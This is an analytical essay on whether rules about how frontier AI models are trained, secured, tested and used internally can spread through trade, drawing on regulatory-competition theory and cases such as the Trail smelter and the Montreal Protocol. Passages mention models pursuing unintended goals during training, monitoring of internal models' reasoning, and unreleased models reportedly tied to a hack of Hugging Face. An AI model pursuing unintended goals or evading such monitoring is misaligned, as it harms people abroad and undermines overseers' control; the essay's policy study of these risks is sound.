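# Harm Abroad from AI Training and Internal Deployment, and the Theory That Production Rules Stay Local

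## Product rules, process rules and how a frontier model is made

Governments regulate traded goods in two ways. A *product standard* is a rule about the properties of the good itself, such as a limit on a car's exhaust emissions. A *process standard* is a rule about how a producer makes the good, such as a limit on a steel mill's smoke. An importing country can test a foreign car's emissions at the border and turn the car away if it fails. It can't tell from inspecting a steel beam whether the mill met a smoke limit, because filters on the mill's chimneys don't change the beam.

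Trade puts pressure on both product and process rules, and the study of that pressure is called regulatory competition. Its best-known prediction is a race to the bottom, in which governments successively relax their rules to keep their industries competitive with rivals in laxer countries. Yet *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay introducing a volume on globalisation and national regulation, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the question dispute that prediction. In the usual counterexample, California tightened its exhaust limits for cars, and most other US states soon did the same. Holzinger and Knill (2004), in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, explain why. California was allowed to apply its limits to cars from manufacturers elsewhere, so nobody could escape the limits by building outside the state. Licensing a car is also expensive, and manufacturers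 prefer to do it only once. When a big market adopts a strict rule, a manufacturer therefore has a reason to want the same rule everywhere.

The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. It is also commonly called *trading up*, after his book *Trading Up*. Stricter rules spread through trade as producers and their governments adopt the standards of a large, strict market. This seems to happen across national borders too. Neumayer and Perkins (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to countries with strict exhaust rules tend to have stricter exhaust rules themselves. They claim only that this correlation is consistent with trading up.

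Steel is different because filters raise a mill's costs, so a government that demands them handicaps its own mills against foreign ones. Foreign mills gain nothing by fitting filters, since their beams already sell everywhere. Holzinger and Knill add that governments have no opportunity to put up a special trade barrier against steel from a dirty mill. They describe a widely shared expectation that process standards will therefore settle at the level of the laxest country. They also concede that there is little evidence of this happening, perhaps because environmental costs are often too small to make a company move a factory. It is safer to predict that strict process standards will stay in the countries that have them than that they will collapse.

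Another argument for the same prediction does not depend on costs. If the mill's smoke falls only on the country where it stands, importers have no reason to care about the mill. Smoke is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The *local-harm premise* is the claim that externalities from production fall only on the producing country, so importing countries have no interest in foreign process standards. Whether that holds for artificial intelligence depends on what AI companies possess, and what they do with it, before they sell anything.

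### From training run to release

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. The *home jurisdiction* is the country or state where the developer is based and trains its models. An *importing jurisdiction* is a country or union where people use a model built elsewhere. Most countries are importing jurisdictions for most frontier models.

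In the first stage, training, the developer collects and cleans an enormous body of text and other data, then processes it on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further rounds follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Training produces a set of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

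A developer usually has more than one set of weights for a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Developers need such versions, for instance to find out what the model could do for a malicious user if its refusals failed. The most dangerous version a company holds may therefore be one it never intended to sell.

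Testing overlaps with training. The developer, sometimes with outside groups, checks what the model can do and how it behaves. Many of the tests run the model as an *agent*, which is software that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These tests can reveal a capability that nobody else knows about yet. Testing showed that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic decided on that evidence not to make the model generally available, but the model already had the capability.

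Next, the developer's own staff start to use the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define *internal deployment* as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that a company uses for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. Their definition is better for an auditor who wants to know what could go wrong inside a company. For a question about trade, exclusive use is the harder case, because a model that no outsider can buy is never sold across a border. Below, "internal deployment" therefore means use only within the organisation, before release or without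 any release.

The work in question is significant. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal models and the employees who use them often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, proprietary code and the model weights themselves. Stix and colleagues considered the permissions an internal model might hold, including the power to change code in the company's own repository, but labelled the exercise speculative because companies had published almost nothing. More is public now. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases, and Anthropic's report of a fourfold average gain in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview. Outsiders still learn about these uses mainly when a company chooses to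 mention them.

The length of this stage varies widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months before release. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022, and Stix and colleagues say the public first got it in early 2024. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has been getting shorter, and point to GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks. They note that this figure is a minimum, because OpenAI may have been using the model for longer.

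Some models may never be released. Pistillo (2025) observes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or last for the model's whole lifetime. A model that speeds up AI research is worth a lot to its owner and would be worth as much to a competitor, who could also train a cheaper imitation on its answers (called distillation). One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their strongest model internal, distill it themselves and sell only the resulting smaller models. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees saw pressure to release, including the need for revenue and the industry's habit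 of boasting.

Events since then have supported the half who expected secrecy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports, from more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that people inside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models had already been responsible for the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

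If a developer releases the model, outsiders get access through a website, a programming interface or a download of the weights. A product in the ordinary sense exists only at this stage, and it may differ from the model that came out of training. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, for general use, came with additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. A product standard could require those safeguards, but it would not change what the company, or a thief, could do with the underlying weights.

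### Why "process" is the right word

Most product regulation assumes that the danger lies in use by the customer. Regulators want crash tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs, and both can wait until just before sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a research group that evaluates frontier models, argues that testing AI just before release comes too late, because merely possessing a powerful model or using it internally creates externalities. Somebody may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly while training is still under way.

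Theft is the extreme case. A company can withdraw a product to end the danger from its customers, and it can stop its own staff from using the model, but METR points out that the trained weights remain worth stealing even if nobody ever runs the model again. The essay therefore recommends acting early in a model's life, by forecasting capabilities before training, securing the weights before building anything stronger, testing before widespread internal use and monitoring what happens inside the company. It compares these measures to the security that governments already require of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, long before those laboratories have anything to sell.

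These are process standards in the steel-mill sense, as one company's list of precautions makes plain. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described a model that resists attempts to talk it out of its safeguards and applies age-appropriate limits for users under 18. An importing country could test for either. The same document lists measures for the period of development:

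- stricter isolation of the model
- encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training
- monitoring of everything the model does in internal use, including its written reasoning
- an evaluation of its behaviour that can block internal use

A customer in Lisbon who asks Astra a question would get the same answer if OpenAI had left every checkpoint unencrypted. Similarly, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first such review, before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely. The review was meant to protect the company's internal systems, and it need not have changed the version that outside partners later received.

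Product rules and process rules partly overlap. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to the data mix in its early training and to how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. Those are decisions about process, and a buyer can observe their results. A strict rule about how a model on sale behaves could therefore change some of what happens in training, much as a strict exhaust limit changes what happens in an engine plant. But it could not change security measures such as the locks on the server room. Security, monitoring and early testing matter most to people who might be harmed before any sale, and they are also the measures least likely to show in the product.

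### The argument in five premises

Together, the theory of trading up and the facts about AI development suggest an argument that countries with strict rules have a stake in how foreign companies build their models, and perhaps some power over it. The argument runs as follows.

1. Process standards do not trade up, because the harms of production stay in the producing country and importers have no interest in preventing them.
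2. Harms from the development of frontier models fall on other countries as well.
3. The home jurisdiction, left to itself, will not prevent enough of that harm.
4. Importing jurisdictions therefore have an interest in how foreign developers train, guard, test and internally use their models.
5. That interest can change how developers make their models.

Premise 1 predicts that process standards stay local because the harm they address stays local. Holzinger and Knill make the same prediction based on costs and market access, without considering where the pollution falls. If they are right about the mechanism, evidence that harm from AI development crosses borders would refute one explanation of why process standards stay local, but the standards might stay local anyway.

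The argument fails without premise 3, which is easy to overlook. The theft of an American company's weights would endanger Americans as well as foreigners. If the American government, considering only its own people, already required security good enough to stop the thieves, foreigners would be protected too and would have little more to ask for. The fourth premise therefore depends on both harm that crosses the border and a home government that does too little about it.

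The last step is the weakest because premise 4 can be true and premise 5 false. A jurisdiction can have an interest in how something is made abroad without having the means to influence it. A country downwind of a foreign steel mill has good reason to want filters on the chimneys, but if it buys none of the mill's steel and has no treaty with the mill's government, it can do little more than complain. An importing jurisdiction ordinarily has power because it can refuse a sale. If a developer keeps its strongest model for its own researchers, there is no sale of that model to refuse, so any pressure has to depend on something else the developer wants, such as permission to keep selling its other models there.

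## The claim that harm from production stays at home

Few trade theorists claim that harm from production stays at home, although that claim is attributed to them in the argument's first premise. They broadly agree that strict process standards tend not to spread through trade, but most explain this by trade law or the cost of compliance, and some assume that pollution crosses borders.

### Who holds the premise

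David Vogel comes closest to making this claim. His *Trading up* (1995) deals mainly with rules on traded products, in fields such as food safety and European environmental law. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, he and Robert Kagan restate the book's main limitation, which is that the California effect may work largely for product rules, because those rules directly affect health, safety and the environment in the country where people use the product. For example, a country that requires cleaner exhausts improves its own air, while requiring filters on a foreign steel mill would improve the air elsewhere.

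That reasoning depends on the premise that harm stays local, but Vogel and Kagan never state the premise or treat it as always true. Later in the same essay, they accept that weak production rules abroad can damage something people in stricter countries value, such as the ozone layer, and that this gives those countries a reason to apply pressure.

The other obvious source is the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whose *Community and Autonomy* (2010) reprints his two main papers on the subject, from 1996 and 1997. The 1996 paper is about European law. The treaties let a member state block an import that endangers health, but they give it no legal ground to exclude, tax or otherwise discriminate against steel because the mill that made it was dirty.

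A common European rule would solve the problem, and Scharpf explains why the poorer members would veto one. Their factories were less productive, so they stayed in business by paying less for labour and pollution control. Industrial labour in Portugal cost about a sixth of what it cost in Germany. German pollution rules would have closed many of those factories. Even a uniformly lax rule would have hurt them by letting their more productive rivals cut costs too, so the poorer countries did best with no agreement.

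That argument does not depend on whether pollution crosses borders. In the 1997 paper, Scharpf explicitly sets aside cross-border pollution and damage to the global environment, because no national government could ever have dealt with those alone. He wanted to study the local problems that countries had always managed by themselves, and he does not claim that all harm from production is local. He also thought that richer countries had an interest in foreign rules even when the harm was local, since their governments and unions worried about losing business to dirtier competitors.

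The legal scholar Richard Stewart had already made similar points about law and cost in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* (1993). He thought it was probably illegal for a country to offset the cost of its own strict process rules with import bans or special duties. A trade panel had recently ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna, imposed because the boats killed too many dolphins. But Stewart rejected outright the premise that harm from production stays local. One of his explanations for lax process standards was that the harm falls on others. For many years Britain did not control sulphur from its power stations, because most of the damage was in Scandinavia and elsewhere abroad.

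In *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response* (2003), Katharina Holzinger assumes the opposite of the local-harm premise. She considers only environmental damage that crosses borders, leaving out purely domestic rules such as local noise limits, and still predicts that process standards will fall under free trade. The premise is therefore a poor summary of this literature. Only Vogel's explanation needs it, and that explanation requires only a rough tendency for harm to stay local.

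### Interest, leverage and competition

These writers give three different reasons why process standards might stay local:

- *Interest*: production abroad does not harm importers, so they have no reason to demand changes to it.
- *Leverage*: importers cannot refuse goods because of how somebody made them, so they cannot enforce a demand.
- *Competition*: strict rules raise a producer's costs without making the goods sell any better, so producers resist the rules and governments hesitate to impose them.

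If the wind changes and the mill's smoke drifts over the importing country, that country now has a reason to care about the mill, but its legal position and the price of filters stay the same.

Holzinger models this situation as a game between two countries that share the same air. Each chooses either a lax rule, which provides one unit of protection, or a strict rule, which provides two. Every unit benefits both countries. To illustrate her conditions, suppose a unit costs the country providing it 10 and is worth 12 to a green country and 8 to its neighbour. If trade plays no part, the green country adopts the strict rule because the extra unit is worth 12 to it, while the neighbour stays lax because the extra unit is worth only 8.

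Now suppose the two countries trade freely, and a country with a stricter rule than its neighbour loses 5 in business to that neighbour. Being strict now costs the green country an extra 15 and still brings only 12, so it chooses the lax rule too. It ends up with a net benefit of 14 and the neighbour with 6, whereas they would have had 28 and 12 if both had been strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better with the lax rule whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been strict. The strict rule disappears even though each country has an interest in the other's rules.

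Holzinger also considers a case where the green country may ban goods made under lax rules. The ban protects its producers well enough for it to stay strict, but the neighbour, which has an equal share of the market, remains lax. Strict rules spread only when they are product standards and a country may exclude goods that break them, as California could with cars. If Holzinger is right, an importer could have an interest and some leverage and still see no trading up. Her model is very simple, however, and a large importer facing a small exporter might do better.

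Two cases in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* offer some evidence on what importers can do about harm from abroad. Other jurisdictions' lax rules on money laundering hurt the big financial centres, but those jurisdictions had no reason to tighten their rules and may have profited from leaving them alone. The centres got stricter rules adopted by pressing international institutions to force the change. Countries that wanted to conserve fish had less success. Several treaties let them refuse unsustainably caught fish, but the boats could sell their catch elsewhere.

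Jonathan Golub found that common product rules in the European Union often rose towards the standards of its greener members, which could keep out products that failed those standards. These members could not keep out products because of how they were made, and, as this lack of leverage would predict, many common process rules only codified what most members already did. Trade law has loosened somewhat since the 1990s, notably in a dispute over shrimp nets that killed turtles, so importing countries may now have more leverage over production than Scharpf and Stewart supposed.

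Holzinger and Knill treat binding international agreements as a separate mechanism from competition between national rules. Governments usually turn to such agreements when externalities make them interdependent. If that is right, cross-border harm makes negotiation more likely but does not cause trading up.

The evidence for the competition reason is weaker. Vogel, too, thought the costs were usually small, and some process standards do spread. Neumayer and Perkins cite Lovely and Popp's finding that developing countries more open to trade tended to limit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from production earlier. Neumayer and Perkins also describe how investment might spread such standards. Multinationals often bring their cleaner equipment to the countries they invest in, because redesigning it for each country is expensive, and then lobby the host government to require the same of local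 rivals.

Stewart also doubts that competition usually produces a prisoner's dilemma. A government that fears losing business can weigh that loss, like any other, against the benefit of cleaner air. It may choose a laxer rule than it would without competition, but that choice need not be a mistake.

Stewart does see a danger when governments have to guess at each other's plans. In his example, a rich country wants the highest of three levels of protection and a poorer one wants the middle level. The poorer country wants to keep a cost advantage but doesn't know what the rich country will do, so it picks the lowest level to be safe. The rich country, which will tolerate a gap of only one level, then picks the middle one. Both end up a level below what they wanted. He still thinks lost competitiveness is a poor reason for common process rules. Serious harm to other countries is a much better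 one, because a government has no reason to take that harm into account.

### When the home jurisdiction acts alone

A little arithmetic makes the point about externalities more precise. Suppose that a safeguard costs C and that the home jurisdiction bears the whole cost. The safeguard prevents harm worth B across the world. A share s of that harm would have fallen abroad, and this is the *foreign share of harm*. The home jurisdiction spares itself the remaining (1 − s)B. If it cares only about its own people, it adopts the safeguard when

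(1 − s)B > C.

The world as a whole gains from a safeguard whenever B > C. But if (1 − s)B does not also exceed C, the country that would pay for the safeguard does not adopt it, because it would get too little of the benefit. The table shows the results for B = 100 and C = 30.

| Foreign share (s) | Harm prevented at home | Harm prevented abroad | Does the home jurisdiction act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
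| 0.05 | 95 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 30 | 70 | Indifferent |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | No |

In this example, a safeguard would cost the home jurisdiction 30 and prevent harm of 100. If the foreign share of that harm is 0.05, the home jurisdiction adopts the safeguard because it avoids a loss of 95, and foreigners avoid a loss of 5 without paying anything. If the foreign share is 0.9, the home jurisdiction would avoid a loss of only 10, so it declines, and importing jurisdictions lose 90 that the safeguard would have saved.

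Harm to foreigners is therefore not enough to cause a failure. The home jurisdiction still has sufficient reason to act when half the harm falls abroad, and loses it only when the foreign share exceeds 1 − C/B, which is 0.7 here. If the harm were ten times as large and the safeguard cost the same, the threshold would be 0.97. A government facing a large enough disaster will pay for a cheap safeguard even if nearly all the victims would be foreign.

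The same arithmetic can include competition and leverage. If the safeguard also costs the home jurisdiction 20 in business lost to foreign rivals, C rises to 50 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Leverage adds a penalty for refusing the safeguard. With C at 30 and a foreign share of 0.9, adopting the safeguard would leave the home jurisdiction 20 worse off, so importers could change its mind by threatening to take away more than 20 worth of trade, if it believed the threat.

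The importers could also help pay for the safeguard, which costs 30 and is worth 10 to the home jurisdiction. Suppose that nine importers share the loss of 90 equally. Each would gain 10 from the safeguard, so none would pay the full 30 alone, or even the 20 that the home jurisdiction would need to break even. If three of them gave 7 each, the home jurisdiction would have to pay only 9 for its benefit of 10, and each of the three would gain 3 overall. But the other six would gain 10 each without paying, so every importer would prefer to let others contribute.

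This is the ordinary problem of paying for something that benefits everyone. Holzinger distinguishes being able to provide a common good from being willing to. A country will provide one alone only if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* summarises work by Genschel and Plümper, who therefore look at the smallest group of countries that would gain by cooperating even if nobody joined them. The smaller this group can be, the more likely an agreement is. It also helps if importers already act as a bloc. A union of five of the nine would lose 50 without the safeguard, so it would pay the full 30 alone if necessary.

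Stewart defends payments of this kind against the charge that they are bribes, but he is thinking of rich countries helping poor ones. Few importers would want to pay the United States to have its AI companies secure their model weights.

The inequality also assumes that the home government serves its own people competently. Stewart lists reasons why it might not, including corruption, short-sightedness and too much deference to industry. A government may therefore neglect a safeguard even when the foreign share is only 0.05. Foreigners would suffer too, but the cause would be bad government at home, and that government's own citizens would suffer most.

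### Which harms count

The foreign share depends on what counts as harm from production, and a few kinds of harm are hard to place.

A producer's bad practices can harm foreign buyers through the product. A farmer who sprays too much pesticide leaves residues on the fruit. Stewart classes limits on such residues as product regulation, which seems right, because an inspector can measure the residue and turn the shipment away. One way to separate product harms from production harms is to ask which would still occur if the finished goods never left the warehouse. The residue would poison no customers, but a mill's smoke would still drift over the border. By this test, the harm comes from the product if a flaw in training leads a model on sale to give dangerous advice, and from production if a thief copies the weights of a model that the developer never releases.

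The line between product rules and process rules can move, however. Scharpf notes that workplace safety rules look like process rules, but manufacturers build the required protections into machine tools, which are themselves traded products. Machine makers then want the same rules everywhere, for the same reason carmakers do.

Moral concern about production is harder to fit into this claim. Scharpf mentions shoppers who look for a union label on clothes, and drivers who boycotted Shell over its Brent Spar oil installation. Such concern can affect what happens abroad. The European Community used access to its fur market to get stricter rules on leg traps abroad, although the traps posed no danger to Europeans. This had more effect on Canada than on the United States. Similarly, Greenhill and colleagues found that workers' collective rights in exporting countries depend more on those rights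 in the countries they sell to than on how much they trade overall.

Harm abroad should include only physical or financial effects on people in other countries, with moral concern treated as a separate reason for those countries to take an interest. Stewart would probably count a Danish shopper's distress about a foreign sweatshop as an externality, since he includes foreigners' distress at the loss of rare species among the harms that a country with rainforest ignores. But if disapproval counts as harm, the premise that harm stays local is false for any practice that somebody abroad dislikes, and the share of harm that falls abroad depends on public opinion. Danes may have a good reason to want the sweatshop closed even though it injures nobody in Denmark. The worry about cheaper competitors that Scharpf described is another such reason, though a country with no frontier AI developers would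 hardly share it.

Small risks of very large harm count at their expected value, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm from 2% to 1%, it prevents an expected 100 units of harm a year. People abroad bear their part of that risk even in years when no disaster occurs.

Nobody can observe the probability directly. Suppose the home government thinks the safeguard would cut the chance by only a quarter of a percentage point. It then values the safeguard at 25 and won't pay 30 for it, even if all the victims would be its own citizens. Such a dispute is about evidence and has little to do with the foreign share.

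Past incidents can also be a bad guide to the foreign share of expected harm. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance each year of an accident that costs 100, all of it at home, and a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 9,000, nine-tenths of it abroad. About ten in every eleven incidents would be purely domestic, and most decades would pass without a disaster, so an official who went by the record would probably put the foreign share close to zero. But the expected harm is 100 a year, of which 81 falls abroad. Only 19 falls at home, so the home jurisdiction would not spend 30 a year even on a safeguard that prevented all the harm.

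## Earlier cases in which production harmed other countries

Factories were harming people in other countries long before AI existed. The injured countries tried arbitration, treaties, import bans and, most recently, a carbon charge on imports. Only some of these measures did much to change how foreign producers made things.

### Fumes from the Trail smelter

In the 1930s a Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941), from the United Nations' series of arbitral awards, describes a plant in a gorge about seven miles from the American border. The plant provided jobs in Canada, but the wind usually blew down the river valley and carried much of its smoke, which contained sulphur dioxide, onto farms and forests in Washington State.

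The United States complained to the Canadian government rather than acting as a customer of the smelter. A joint commission of the two countries investigated and reported in 1931. In 1935 they signed a convention under which Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932 and a tribunal would settle the rest. The tribunal had an American member, a Canadian member and a Belgian chairman. Its powers came entirely from the convention, so it could judge Canada only because Canada had consented.

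The tribunal inspected the smelter and the land downwind, and it had readings from automatic sulphur dioxide recorders on both sides of the border. Even so, in 1938 it told the two governments that its data were too poor for a permanent decision, and the governments gave it more than two extra years. In the meantime, it put the smelter under temporary controls and awarded damages for 1932 to 1937. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, puts those damages at $78,000.

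The tribunal issued its final decision in 1941, ten years after the joint commission's report. It held that no state may use its territory, or allow others to use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, when the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". It ordered the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington and found no new damage since its first award. By then, the smelter's process had changed.

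International lawyers have extended this principle beyond fumes and call it the no-harm rule. They now usually read it as a duty of *due diligence*, which means a state must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries from activities on its territory. The International Court of Justice took that view in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. On this reading, a state that takes reasonable precautions owes its neighbours nothing under the rule if an accident harms them anyway. Neighbours may also have no court to go to if the state refuses to accept a court's jurisdiction.

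### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) harmed people worldwide, whereas the Trail smelter's victims lived just down the valley. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam, and as cleaning solvents. CFCs thin the ozone layer in the upper atmosphere, which blocks most ultraviolet light, and thinner ozone means more skin cancer and cataracts. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) notes that a given emission does the same damage wherever it occurs.

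In 1978 the United States unilaterally banned CFCs in most aerosols, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. A large country can gain enough from its own cuts to justify the cost of some of them, even if other countries do nothing. But CFC use in developing countries was likely to grow quickly as more people bought refrigerators, and that growth could have more than offset these cuts. Governments therefore agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit both production and consumption, and they later tightened the limits into a phase-out.

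The parties to the Montreal Protocol also agreed to restrict trade with countries that had not joined. Members stopped importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990. A list of products containing CFCs, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols, took effect in 1992, and members had a year to ban imports of those products from non-members. Inspectors can enforce either ban by examining the goods.

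*Article 4* of the original treaty, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, gave members five years to decide whether they could also ban goods "produced with, but not containing" the chemicals. Such a ban would have been a process standard in the strict sense. For example, electronics firms used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and the solvent left no trace on the finished board.

In 1993 the treaty's expert panel advised against such a ban. According to the OECD, the panel found that laboratories could detect residues in some goods, but only at great expense, and could detect none in electronics cleaned with CFCs. The ban would also have covered a huge range of goods, including flash-frozen food. Each item accounted for a tiny amount of CFC, so the cost of testing would have far exceeded the benefit to the ozone layer. Members accepted the advice. UNEP's *Decision V/17* declares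 the ban "not feasible" at that stage and asks the panel to keep the question under review.

The possibility of a ban may already have had an effect. South Korea made enough CFCs to meet 52% of its consumption in 1990, up from 36% a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient, so losing access to imported CFCs was not much of a threat. Losing its electronics customers was a bigger threat, because it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. South Korea joined in 1992, the year before members concluded that they could not enforce a ban on such goods.

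The OECD lists several other reasons Korea may have joined the Montreal Protocol, including public concern, technical help, and signals from multinational companies that CFCs were being phased out. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. Korea's CFC consumption was still 15% higher in 1994 than in 1986, while consumption fell by 88% in the European Community and 85% in Japan.

Few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol before 1990, and India and China wanted money. That year, members agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. Its budget was $240 million for 1991 to 1993, including $80 million to cover India and China, and a little over $1 billion for the following six years. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the fund from that of the trade restrictions, and suggests that they reinforced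 each other. The fund brought in the two largest developing countries, and each new member then reduced the market open to countries still outside the treaty.

Switching away from CFCs also cost less than industry had predicted. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. Electronics makers gave up CFCs without any importer having to inspect circuit boards.

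### Dolphins, turtles and trade law

The Montreal Protocol's members had agreed to its trade restrictions. But in two disputes over fishing, the United States acted alone in trying to change foreign production.

In the eastern Pacific, schools of yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, so boats that net the tuna also trap dolphins. American law set dolphin-protection standards for the country's own fleet and banned tuna from any country that could not prove it met them. Mexico challenged the ban in 1991 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and a panel ruled in its favour. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT system in 1995, the panel was concerned that if the American argument succeeded, any country could refuse another's goods merely because their environmental or social policies differed.

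GATT members never adopted that ruling. Mexico chose to negotiate with Washington, and a second ruling in 1994, after a complaint by the European Union, was not adopted either. Dolphin deaths in the fishery fell steeply in those years, but the embargo was probably not the only cause, because big American canners had stopped buying tuna caught with dolphins and the fishing countries had agreed on limits of their own. The first panel did not object to "dolphin-safe" labels, which left the choice to shoppers.

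The tuna case is better evidence about leverage than about the premise that harm from production stays local, because Mexican nets did Americans little or no physical or financial harm. Americans objected to the nets on moral grounds.

Sea turtles are closer to a shared resource, since they migrate through the waters of several countries. They drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers unless the nets have a turtle excluder device, which lets turtles escape. In 1987 the United States began requiring these devices on its own boats. A 1989 law barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, unless the United States certified that the exporting country protected turtles comparably or that its fishing posed no threat to them. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

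The exporting countries won at first on broad grounds. A panel held that a country could not make access to its market depend on an exporting country's conservation policies, because conflicting demands from many importing countries would wreck the trading system. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from such panels, overturned that reasoning. The treaty contains exceptions for purposes such as protecting health and conserving exhaustible natural resources. The Appellate Body observed that many measures within those exceptions are likely to impose conditions on exporting countries, so a blanket rule against such conditions would make most of the exceptions useless.

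The Appellate Body then considered whether the turtles were sufficiently connected to the United States. All five species that the law protected occur in American waters, although nobody claimed that every population visits them. The Appellate Body found this a "sufficient nexus". It declined to say whether the exception had a territorial limit, which left open whether an importing country could protect animals that never came near its coast.

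Interest and leverage are therefore harder to separate than they seem. The United States had an interest in the turtles because they crossed its waters, and that interest helped give it the legal power to refuse shrimp. The ban would have had a weaker legal basis if the turtles had lived entirely in the Bay of Bengal. At least under this exception, an importer that can show a physical link to its own territory has a better case than one that simply disapproves of how the goods were produced.

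The United States still lost, because of the way it had applied the law. The Appellate Body found four main faults:

- *Rigidity.* American officials required essentially the same programme as their own, whatever the conditions in the exporting country. They even turned away shrimp from boats that used the devices, if the boats fished in the waters of an uncertified country.
- *Lack of negotiation.* The United States had concluded a turtle convention with countries in the Americas, but had made no serious attempt at one with the four that complained.
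- *Unequal treatment.* Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean had three years to adopt the devices, and more help with the technology. Everyone else had four months.
- *Lack of due process.* Applicants had no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

None of these faults invalidated the ban itself. The United States revised its guidelines, and a later report of the WTO Appellate Body describes the excluder devices as still central to the programme. India Environment Portal's *In through the backdoor* (2001) reports that in October 2001 the Appellate Body held that the United States was justified in keeping out shrimp from countries that did not use the devices.

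Some fishing did change. To be certified, the fourteen countries around the Caribbean had to commit to requiring the devices on every commercial shrimp trawler by May 1994. Such a commitment could lapse, however. Brazil held a certificate in January 1998 but lost it before the appeal hearing later that year.

### Carbon dioxide and the EU border charge

Carbon dioxide is the hardest case for the view that cross-border harm makes process standards spread. A tonne of it from a steel mill warms the climate equally wherever the mill is, so importing countries have had an interest in foreign mills' emissions since they understood the problem. Yet for decades they did almost nothing about those emissions at the border. Governments were also reluctant to put their own mills at a disadvantage for a benefit that went mostly to other countries.

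The European Union has now gone further than any other large market by charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports. Its own factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, but for years it gave heavy industry many of those permits free. Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the EU created its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) to replace the free permits as protection against competitors from countries with lower carbon costs. The mechanism has been fully in force since January 2026 and applies the EU's internal carbon price to imports of iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

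Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives two official aims, to promote decarbonisation around the world and to prevent *carbon leakage*, which happens when production moves to countries with laxer climate rules. The second aim concerns European factories as much as foreign ones. Global harm had given the EU a reason to want cleaner steel everywhere for decades, but the EU seems to have adopted a border measure because European mills faced paying in full for their emissions while their foreign competitors paid nothing.

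Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on December 1, 2026 to expand and strengthen the scheme. The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026) adds that the charge will extend to 417 downstream goods from January 2028. That would close a gap, since a charge on steel alone gives manufacturers a reason to turn the steel into other goods before shipping it to Europe.

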